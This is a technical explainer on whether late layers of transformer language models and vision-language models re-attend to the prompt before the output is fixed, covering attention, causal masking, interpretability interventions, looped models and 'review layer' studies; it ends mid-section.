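# Do the late layers of deep transformers re-read the input before the output is fixed?

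## How a transformer reads its input and produces an output

A language model given the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" passes it through dozens of layers before producing the word "Rome". In the standard design, every layer has access to the question. Do the layers near the end still use that access, or do they only work on what earlier layers have gathered?

Almost all such models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original network had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation, each six layers deep. Today's language models mostly keep only the decoder and give it more layers, with 34 in Google's small Gemma-3-4B-it and 93 in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each run of a decoder-only model predicts only the next piece of text, so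 the model runs repeatedly to produce a longer answer. The question about Italy comes from *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024), one of the studies in the dispute, and is short enough to follow all the way through.

### From words to the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. It might split "What is the capital of Italy?" into seven tokens: "What", "is", "the", "capital", "of", "Italy" and "?". Tokenizers differ, and they often split rarer words into pieces. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up each token's row in a large learned table, the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, which is a list of 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B-it, the model that *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studies. At this stage the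 vector for "Italy" is the same in every sentence, except for any marker of word order that the model adds to it.

From here on the model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The update, in the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, is

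$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding. The term $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_i^{l}$ the output of its feed-forward part. The layers run from 1 to $L$. (Models also rescale the vectors before each part, a step that such formulas usually omit.)

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers say that a layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies it by a learned matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds the result of its computation.

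The rest of this report distinguishes the input positions from the answer position. The input positions hold the content of the prompt, such as "capital" and "Italy". The answer position is the last one, here the question mark, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at that position. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the question, so the answer position is the last of those tokens.

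### Attention

Attention is the only part of the network that passes information between positions, so a late layer can re-read the word "Italy" from another position only through attention.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. A head in layer $l$ starts by computing three kinds of vector:

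$$q_i = x_i^{l-1}W_Q,\qquad k_j = x_j^{l-1}W_K,\qquad v_j = x_j^{l-1}W_V$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the position that collects information. The keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ belong to the positions it can collect from: the keys determine how much each one contributes, and the values are the content that moves. The head then computes weights and an output:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

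Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add to one. The matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the sum over all heads in the layer is $a_i^{l}$. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where training stalls.

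This example uses invented numbers and shortens the prompt to three tokens, "capital", "Italy" and "?". One head at the answer position "?" has $d_k = 4$ and the query $(2, 1, 0, 1)$.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| Italy | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 2) |
| ? | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 1) |

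The weighted sum of the values is $0.114\cdot(1,0) + 0.844\cdot(0,2) + 0.042\cdot(1,1) = (0.156,\ 1.730)$. The head multiplies this by $W_O$, and the model adds the product to the stream at "?". Most of the added information comes from the "Italy" position.

The dispute depends on the superscript $l-1$ in the formulas. A head in layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the vectors at the input positions after layer $l-1$, never from the raw words. The difference hardly matters in layer 1, but by layer 25 of 34, the vector at "Italy" contains everything the previous 24 layers added to it.

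Those additions can be substantial. Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" after layer 40 of GPT-2's 48, and its top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", none of which is in the prompt. Similarly, because "Italy" comes after "What is the capital of", the vector at its position could already hold something close to "Rome". A late layer that attends to "Italy" may therefore be retrieving a result already computed there rather than rereading the question.

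Because the residual stream is a running sum, every sublayer reads only the stream's most recent state (*Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, 2026). Layer 30 therefore has no separate access to what layer 3 added.

Some of the newest models work differently. Kimi (2026) describes a mechanism in Kimi K3 that retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively instead of summing them uniformly. Attention over positions is also more limited. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, only 24 of the model's 93 layers attend over the full preceding text, and in K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, each query in those layers can attend to at most 2,048 positions. The other 69 layers use a variant that requires less computation and keeps a compressed running summary of the text, so a late layer of that kind cannot single out the word "Italy".

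### The feed-forward part and the output step

After attention, each layer runs every position's vector through a small network of its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this feed-forward part as

$$m_i^{l} = g\big((x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l})\,W_{\mathrm{in}}\big)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), $g$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ shrinks the result back. The computation at "?" involves no other position. It can transform what attention has already delivered and combine it with facts stored in the weights, but it cannot fetch anything from "Italy". A great deal of late processing could therefore go on without any new look at the input.

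After the last layer the model turns the vector at the answer position into a prediction:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x_n^{L}\,W_U\right)$$

Here $n$ is the answer position and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax converts the scores into the probabilities $p$. The program that runs the model then either takes the most probable token or samples one at random according to $p$. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process in detail. If the token is "Rome", the program appends it to the text and runs the model again, with "Rome" as the new answer position. In that sense a transformer reads its prompt again for every token it writes, which nobody disputes. The open question is whether the late layers re-read the input within a single run.

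The output step applies at every position, so the model also predicts what follows "capital" and what follows "Italy", although users never see those predictions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stress that each vector therefore has two uses. The model uses the vector at "Italy" to predict the next token and to supply keys and values to later positions. These two uses may conflict. Near the top of the stack, the vector may have more to do with the question mark that comes next than with the country.

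### What the causal mask rules out

The sums in the attention formula run only over positions $j \le i$, so a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. This restriction is called the causal mask. Implementations add minus infinity to the score of every later position, and the softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token from the text instead of learning to predict it.

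The mask prevents "Italy" from affecting the vector at "capital" in any layer, because "Italy" comes later. Similarly, if a long passage about Italian cities comes before the question, the model processes the whole passage without using the question, so every vector in the passage would be the same if the question were about rivers.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice reading questions in two orders. Accuracy averaged 69.26% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options. It fell to 54.54% when the passage came last, nearly the same as when they left the passage out. In the second order, the model encodes the options before the passage appears, so the options' vectors contain no information from it. The answer position could still attend to both the passage and the options in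 every layer, but this did not make up the loss. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which have no causal mask, showed a gap of only 0.02 points. Because they are a different kind of model and needed a different scoring method, a test within the same 21 models is more convincing. In that test, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy in the passage-last order by 8.2 points.

Doubling the prompt works on the same principle, since every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven widely used models from early 2025, without step-by-step reasoning. The doubled prompt did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. When the prompt was a list of 50 names followed by "What's the 25th name?", repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini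 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the extra length does not explain the gain.

When a prompt is repeated, every layer can use the question while processing the second copy. A late layer that re-reads the input does something weaker, because its attention heads at the answer position can only read vectors computed in the first pass. A head's query depends on the question, so the question can influence which positions the head reads from, but it cannot change the vectors of a passage that came before the question.

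### The instruments

The architecture allows late layers to re-read the input but does not require it, so researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether they do. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that only observe a model's internal state from techniques that alter it and measure the effect on the output.

Researchers use two common tools to observe a model. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of a head or a layer, usually as a heatmap. The logit lens applies the output step to a vector from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, to estimate which token is most likely at that layer.

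The other methods intervene in the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average or with noise, to see what depends on it. Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced, blocks attention between chosen positions at chosen layers by setting the attention scores to minus infinity. In the three-token example, blocking attention from "?" to "Italy" raises the weights of "capital" and "?" to 0.731 and 0.269, and changes the weighted sum from $(0.156,\ 1.730)$ to $(1.000,\ 0.269)$.

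Activation patching inserts a vector from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues gave a 34-layer model a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced the vector at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" when they replaced it at layer 22 or later.

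## What counts as re-reading the input

When Zahedi and colleagues swapped Russia for Japan at layer 22 or later, the answer no longer changed. The answer position therefore collected the country from the "Russia" position at around layer 22. This was re-reading only if the model had already taken something from the word at an earlier layer. The result could be the same whether the model took something from the word at both layer 5 and layer 22 or took nothing from it until layer 22.

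The idea that late layers go back to the input has no single source, and no paper appears to have introduced the phrase "retrospective layer" for language models. The nearest terms are "review layers" and "Fact Retrospection", from two studies described in the next section. Two other papers use "retrospective" for methods that do not involve a return to the prompt. *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023) describes a "retrospective prompting mechanism" that feeds a model the answers it has already produced, so that it can take them into account in the next one. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "retrospective inference" for a design in which late layers can draw on what earlier layers computed.

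### Weight, use, return and timing

People who say that late layers re-read the input may mean that these layers put attention weight on the prompt, that the output depends on what they take from it, that they return to the prompt after a pause, or that they do so before the output is fixed. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

In the worked example from the previous section, a head at "?" gives "Italy" a weight of 0.844. If only the value vector at "Italy" changed, from $(0, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$, the weight and the attention map would stay the same, but the head would take nothing from "Italy". Something similar happens in trained models with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention but contribute little content. *LayerCake* (2025) mapped the attention of the first answer token across 32 layers and found that the marker that opens the text received strong attention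 in nearly all of them. Because that marker comes first, the causal mask prevents its vector from containing any information from the question.

A late layer can also use the input without returning to it. Suppose the answer position takes a little information from "Italy" at every layer from 5 to 30. Cutting the link at layer 30 would lower the score of "Rome", so that layer does use the word, but it isn't returning to the word because the answer position had not stopped reading it.

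Suppose instead that layers 10 to 28 read nothing from the question, and that the logit lens already ranks "Rome" first from layer 24 onward. At layer 29 a head reads from "Italy" again, and the lead of "Rome" over "Milan" grows from 4 logits to 6, which raises the odds from about 55 to 1 to about 400 to 1. The model has gone back to the question after a gap, but a program that picks the most probable token would have printed "Rome" anyway.

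Models differ in how much room their late layers have to change the answer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applied the logit lens to six models and measured the share of generated tokens whose top candidate became final only in the last quarter of the layers. This share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

### A working definition

The definition that follows is this report's own and comes from no study. Let $z_w$ be the logit of token $w$ at the answer position. The margin $M$ is the lead of the correct answer over its best rival, and $d(l)$ is the fall in that margin when the experimenter cuts all links from the answer position to the input positions at layer $l$ alone:

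$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{w \neq \text{correct}} z_w, \qquad d(l) = M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{cut at } l}$$

A model re-reads the input if $d(l)$ is high in some early layers, then near zero for a stretch of layers, then high again in at least one late layer at or before the settling layer. The settling layer is the first layer from which the lens's top answer stays the same. "Near zero" means no larger than the effect of cutting the same number of links to irrelevant tokens.

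Here are two invented profiles for a 32-layer model. In both, the intact margin is 6 logits and the lens settles on the correct answer at layer 26.

| Layers | $d(l)$ in each layer, profile A | $d(l)$ in each layer, profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4–9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 10–21 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 22–26 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 27–32 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Profile A counts as re-reading. Cutting the links at layer 6 lowers the correct answer's logit lead over its rival by 1.5, and cutting them at layer 15 has no effect. Cutting them at layer 24 lowers the lead by 1.8, which reduces the odds of the correct answer against its rival from about 400 to 1 to about 67 to 1. In Profile B, cutting the links late has an even larger effect, but cutting them early has none. The answer position took nothing that mattered from the input before layer 22, so the model is reading the input late for the first time.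 A study that tested only layers 20 to 32 could not distinguish the two models.

Even profile A doesn't prove that the model re-reads the input. Layers 4 to 9 might read only "capital" and layers 22 to 26 only "Italy", in which case the model would have read each word once. To rule this out, the experimenter has to repeat the cuts word by word and find at least one position that matters in both ranges of layers. The late layers may still collect something new from that position, because a vector such as the one at "Italy" changes between the two ranges.

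*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes what may be a real case of late first reading. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists the panels of a picture that contain a given shape. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a vector, on the comma between two items of the list. At layer 18, a probe identified the next panel in 98.0% of cases. But at layers 15 to 19, attention to that panel was small and no different from attention to the other matching panels. Certain heads do attend mainly to the next panel. For the second answer, they gave it 65.9% of the attention that they gave to matching panels. The model probably works out which panel comes next and then fetches the details it needs from there. But probe accuracies and attention shares cannot establish that the comma position lacked those details before. Measuring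 $d(l)$ for that panel alone would test this.

$d(l)$ can miss a reading that took place. If layers 24 and 25 both fetch the same thing, cutting either one may have no effect. Cutting several neighbouring layers at once helps with this problem. The measure can also register a reading when none occurred. In the example with the zero value vector, "Italy" contributes nothing, yet cutting the link to it changes the head's weighted sum from $(0.156,\ 0.042)$ to $(1.000,\ 0.269)$, because the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two tokens. To address this, the experimenter can keep the weights fixed and replace only the value vectors.

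### Relay tokens

Information from the question can also reach the answer position indirectly. In a chat model, a formatting token after the question might copy the country from "Italy" at layer 10, and the answer position might copy it from that token at layer 25. Cutting every link from the answer position to the question at layer 25 would then have no effect, so $d(25)$ would be zero even though the answer position receives the country at that layer.

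A token that copies input content and passes it on in this way is a relay token. Under the working definition, collecting from a relay does not count as re-reading, because no content leaves the question at layer 25. But since relays can still deliver input content to the answer position, a flat $d(l)$ in the late layers is weak evidence that none arrives there. A second set of cuts, from the answer position to the tokens in between, can test for relayed content. A later section describes a knockout study that makes such cuts.

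*BOS Summary* (2026) deliberately builds a relay into the model. BOS is the beginning-of-sequence marker, the attention sink described above. Later tokens attend to it repeatedly, although in an ordinary model it contains no information about the prompt. While the model processes the prompt, the method lifts the causal mask for this token alone at one chosen layer, so that it can gather information from all of the text and image. From that layer on, every generated token can draw on a summary of the prompt at a position to which it already attends. Heavy late-layer attention to the first token could therefore carry a good deal of input content in such a model.

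### Access to earlier layers

So far, reading has meant moving information from one position to another. It can also mean giving a late layer access to an early one. Ordinary attention does not provide this access across depth, because it connects positions only at the same depth (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) distinguishes access across depth from the question of which positions in the text receive attention.

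The most recent vector may not always be the best one to read. Xiong and colleagues fed the output of a single block of layers at one position into the input of the next position, and varied which block they used. The seventh block worked best in a model with 8 blocks, and the eighth worked best in a model with 10. The advantage over the last block was small, about 0.004 nats of prediction loss (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of that loss), and they trained the model only once for each choice of block. They suggest that the last block's output has become specialized for predicting the next token, which fits the conflict that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe between the two uses of each vector.

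Several designs let late layers reach further back. The one closest to re-reading is Layer-Integrated Memory, which Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, introduced. Queries still come from the latest vectors, but each head computes its keys and values from a mixture of all earlier ones:

$$Z_h^{(r)} = \sum_{m=0}^{r-1} \alpha_{h,m}^{(r)}\, X_m$$

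$X_m$ holds the vectors at all positions after layer $m$, $X_0$ holds the embeddings, and the weights $\alpha$ of head $h$ in layer $r$ add to one. In an ordinary transformer, the weight on $X_{r-1}$ is always 1. Giving weight to earlier layers as well lets the answer position in a late layer attend to the vector for "Italy" from near the start of the network.

Judging by their weights, the trained models used the option. In the middle layers, most heads drew mainly on the latest vectors, but towards the end they shifted to older ones. In the version that sets its weights afresh for each token, the final layer weighted layers 2 to 4 most heavily. In the version with fixed weights, layers 11 to 16 gave more weight to layer 10. Accuracy improved modestly among models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 50 billion tokens, where the two versions averaged 58.4% and 58.3% on a set of benchmarks,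 against 57.7% for a standard model. As with attention weights, a large mixing weight does not prove that the output depends on it.

Attention residuals, the mechanism behind the selective retrieval in Kimi K3, change the residual stream itself. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly different letters:

$$u_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \beta_{l,i}\, o_i, \qquad \beta_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\left(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_j)\right)}$$

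The vector $u_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$ at the same position, $o_0$ is the embedding, and $w_l$ is a learned query for layer $l$. RMSNorm rescales each output so that vectors do not get more weight merely because they are large. An ordinary transformer gives every earlier output a weight of 1, but here layer 30 could take most of its input from the embedding.

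*Attention Residuals* (Chen, 2026), the Kimi team's technical report, reports that the method improved results on every task tested in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Large models often use a coarser version to save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, sums the outputs of four transformer layers into one block, so a late layer can select a finished block but cannot select layer 3 on its own.

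Late layers may have this access without using it selectively. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) measured the weights in a 28-layer model and found that the largest fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers, which it describes as nearly uniform. According to the paper, the original method chooses among running sums, and neighbouring sums are almost identical, so it has few distinct options. The finding may not apply to the formula above, which uses each layer's separate output. When the researchers switched to separate outputs, the largest weight stayed at about 0.6.

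Cai and colleagues' "retrospective inference" applies attention residuals to tables. Their 12-layer model, RETRO, predicts the missing label of a table row by comparing it with labelled rows. They first examined TabICLv2, the model on which they based RETRO, by applying one fixed classifier after each layer to get a prediction. In TabICLv2, 84.4% of the movement in the margin of the correct class occurred in the final third of the layers, compared with 39.3% in a variant with attention residuals. Access to earlier layers was thus associated with less late revision, which is surprising if late layers are expected to use that access to revise the prediction. The comparison is not exact, because in the variant the classifier read the mixture that the next layer receives, which already includes material retrieved from earlier layers.

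### Models that receive the input again on every pass

Looped models run the same layers several times. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its vectors through 22 layers twice and so performs 44 layer computations with the weights of 22. (News reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works in a similar way remain unconfirmed, though he considers it highly likely.) Some looped models also receive the embedded input again on every pass, which researchers call input injection. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses the simplest form:

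$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{Block}\left(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\right)$$

$H^{(0)}$ holds the embeddings of all tokens, and $H^{(t)}$ holds the vectors after pass $t$. Late passes receive a fresh copy of the input even when their computation doesn't require it.

The late passes of Huginn-0125, a looped transformer, clearly need the input to be injected again. The model has 3.5 billion parameters. It runs a core of four layers 16 times and injects the output of two initial layers before each pass. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) reduced the injected signal to a quarter or less for the last four passes only, and none of eight prompts still produced the original next token. They also replaced the injected signal partway through with that of a prompt differing in one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement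 began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes.

This is strong causal evidence of late dependence on the input, but it does not meet the working definition because Huginn depends on the injected input throughout, without a pause. The intervention also changes the signal at every position, so it cannot show how much the answer position draws on the question and how much it draws on its own refreshed vector.

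Wang and Reid caution that the experiment does not establish whether looped models should have injection, because that would take matched training runs with and without it. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did such runs in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. Their models had 730 million parameters, were trained on 336 billion tokens, and performed 112 layer computations per token, most of them in a repeated middle section. The table gives accuracy in percent.

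| Benchmark | Task | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-CoT | Reasoning from worked examples in the prompt | 48.30 | 54.94 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code to a specification | 28.66 | 34.15 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage | 38.99 | 40.38 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 62.02 | 59.51 |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics | 32.80 | 29.20 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that injection helps when the task depends on context or specifications in the prompt, and can interfere with mathematics, perhaps because it keeps pulling the vectors back towards the input while the model is computing intermediate results. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the gain there is nine more problems solved, and Huang and colleagues have not yet repeated the runs with other random seeds. The score on DROP, the task most like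 looking something up in a text, rose by only 1.39 points.

Other groups disagree on whether injection helps. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a looped model failed to train without it. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports better stability and quality when later passes receive the token's embedding, and suggests that without it the vectors drift away from the token they belong to. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that the final training loss was higher with injection (1.90 to 1.91 across four versions) than without it (1.78). The training recipes differ in many ways, and the benefit evidently depends on them.

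None of these designs shows what late layers do in an ordinary transformer. Their layers were trained with extra access to early information and could come to rely on it, as Huginn's did. An ordinary model is trained without that access. Its residual stream may carry the early information forward, so its late layers don't need to fetch it, or may lose some of it along the way. The small gain from Layer-Integrated Memory is compatible with both possibilities. A preference for early layers also doesn't show which position the information comes from. With attention residuals, a late layer at the question mark can take most of its input from the question mark's own embedding and nothing from "Italy".

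## The view that late layers go back to the input

Training adjusts every layer to lower prediction error. Late layers would therefore come to re-read the input if doing so made the next token easier to predict, and there are reasons to think it could.

### Why a second reading could help

An attention head searches the input with a query computed from what has reached the answer position so far. In layer 1, the query at the end of "What is the capital of Italy?" comes from the embedding of the question mark, so it would be the same for a question about rivers. By layer 20, the vector at that position may hold both "capital" and "Italy", so a head can search for something much more specific. Late layers have a larger advantage when the model has to find one thing before it can locate the next. For example, if a picture shows several people with animals and the question is what colour the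 animal beside the tallest person is, the model has to compare the people before it can pick out the animal.

The other reason is that the vector at the answer position has a fixed length, however long the prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model that many of these studies use, receives a picture as 576 tokens. One vector is unlikely to hold every detail of all of them, but the details stay available to any layer at the tokens' own positions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a related view from earlier research, in which early layers predict a statistically likely token and later layers refine that prediction using context.

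These arguments support late reading more than they support re-reading. In the animal example, the model may have taken no information from the mention of the animal before the late layers, so the late reading may be the first. Reading late also limits what the model can do with the information, since only three layers remain to process anything it fetches at layer 29 of 32.

This view also requires that the answer can still change in the late layers. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) applied the logit lens to vision-language models and found that the top token often changes late. In one case, "black" was the top token through the middle layers, but "red" replaced it in the last two. "Red" was wrong, so a late change is not necessarily a correction.

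### Review layers in vision-language models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, make the most direct claim that trained models return to the input. They tested seven vision-language models on six sets of questions about images: VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA, OKVQA, VizWiz and DocVQA. They set the vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and recorded the model's accuracy. They took a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the model depends on the image at that layer.

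Accuracy fell sharply when Song and colleagues zeroed the image in the shallow layers, and at a few layers it nearly collapsed. These "fusion layers" lay mainly within the first 20 layers. Zeroing the image made little difference from about layer 18 to 20, and they conclude that the model had largely finished combining image and text by then. But accuracy fell again in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA when they zeroed the image at one much deeper layer, such as layer 29 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. They call this a review layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before deciding. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had no second drop.

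The size of that drop matters a great deal, but Song and colleagues plot their accuracies without giving the values, and describe the second drop only as "noticeable".

A different method supports their account of the earlier layers. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used images that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They edited the image and patched vectors between the original run and the edited one. The answer depended mostly on the vectors at the image positions in the lower layers and mostly on the vector at the answer position in the higher layers. The two effects crossed at 55% to 58% of the depth, around layer 18 of 32, in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.5. (Patching a single layer at a time put the crossing one or two layers later.) In Qwen2.5-VL they crossed at 73%. So most of the evidence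 from the image has probably reached the answer position long before layer 29, although a smaller amount could still arrive later.

Song and colleagues' other experiments provide less evidence about the review layer. They made Qwen2.5-VL answer from its intermediate layers, and found almost no correct answers before layer 18 and rising accuracy after it. Since Qwen2.5-VL has no review layer, this can't show whether the answer in LLaVA-1.5 can still change at layer 29. They also built a method that crops the image to the regions where attention grew most between an early layer and the last one, then runs the model again with both the crop and the original. Average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.2% in LLaVA and from 75.2% to 77.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. The second pass evidently helps, but it helped Qwen2.5-VL almost as much as LLaVA, even though Qwen2.5-VL has no review layer.

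### What a drop at layer 29 shows

The interpretation of the second drop depends on whether the next layer receives the zeroed vectors or the originals. Song and colleagues write that each layer passes its vectors on to the next, and they describe no step that restores the originals. The table compares the two possibilities for a 32-layer model.

| Layer at which the image vectors become zero | Layers without the image if nothing restores the vectors | Layers without the image if the originals return at the next layer |
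|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25–32 | 25 |
| 29 | 29–32 | 29 |

If the original values return after zeroing, a drop at layer 29 is good evidence that layer 29 uses the image. If nothing restores them, zeroing at layer 25 also removes the image from layer 29. Later layers can't recover it, because the image positions come before the question and can attend only to the opening text and to one another. If layer 29 used the image, performance should therefore also drop when zeroing starts at layer 25, 26, 27 or 28. A drop only at layer 29 suggests that the zeros themselves disturbed the model.

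Zeroing the image vectors could disrupt even a head that takes little from the image. In a Llama-type model such as LLaVA-1.5, a zero vector produces a zero key, which scores zero with every query. That can be much higher than the token's original score. For example, if a hypothetical head gives one text token a score of 3 and each of 576 image tokens a score of −5, the text token receives 84% of the weight. With the image vectors at zero, its share falls to 3% and the rest goes to tokens whose values are zero, so the head passes on almost none of the text. In layer 29, such a head would receive exact zeros only if the vectors were zeroed at that layer. If they were zeroed at layer 25, the layers in between would already have added something to the image positions.

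*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) measured this kind of disturbance in four models on 256 questions. In one condition the researchers zeroed the image vectors once and let the later layers continue to add to them. In the other they zeroed the vectors again after every layer. Neither condition leaves any of the picture at the image positions from that point on, so the accuracies should match if only lost information matters. Instead, repeated zeroing gave higher accuracy in all four models:

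| Model | Advantage of repeated zeroing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 5.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.2 |

When the researchers replaced the image vectors with averages, noise or vectors from other images, repeating the replacement gave no comparable advantage. They conclude that a zeroing curve alone cannot distinguish dependence on the image from the model's response to the intervention. The four tests do not directly check for review layers, since each covers a single layer well below the top, and none of the models tested is among the four in which Song and colleagues saw a second drop.

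Tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B itself come closer. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GQA, one of the six datasets that Song and colleagues used.

| Intervention | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|
| None | 61.95% |
| Discard the image tokens from layer 20 on | 59.13% |
| Skip the image at layer 20 only | 61.66% |
| Discard the image tokens from layer 26 on | 61.91% |
| Skip the image at layer 26 only | 61.40% |

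Discarding the image tokens from layer 26 on also removes the image from layer 29, and it lowered the score by only 0.04 points. Discarding them from layer 20 on lowered it by almost three points, so the same model still used the image somewhere between layers 20 and 25. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* found that on yes-or-no questions, removing the tokens at any layer from 14 to 32 preserved at least 95% of the image's effect on the answer. Late removal also does little harm in other models, including the image-and-audio models in *Stage-adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-modal LLMs* (2026). The next section returns to such studies.

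The two results for layer 26 leave open one way a review layer could exist. Skipping the image at that layer alone did more harm than removing it from there to the end. The difference is only half a point, but the second drop shows the same odd pattern, in which a smaller loss of access does more harm than a larger one. This could happen if one late layer takes something misleading from the image and a neighbouring layer normally corrects for it. Removing the image from only the correcting layer would then do harm that removing it from both would not. Layer 29 would use the image only to offset what its neighbours had taken from it.

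The language model may also explain why some vision-language models have the second drop and others do not. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP process images differently, but both use a version of the language model Vicuna. The two versions have different weights, so they may behave differently. But if both have an upper layer that is sensitive to zeroed vectors, both systems would show the drop without having learned to review the image. Cutting attention to the image at layer 29 alone, while leaving every vector intact, would help distinguish these explanations.

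### Attention that changes and attention that grows

Song and colleagues support the review layer with a second measurement, which involves no zeroing. They compare each layer's attention over the image tokens with that of the final layer, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

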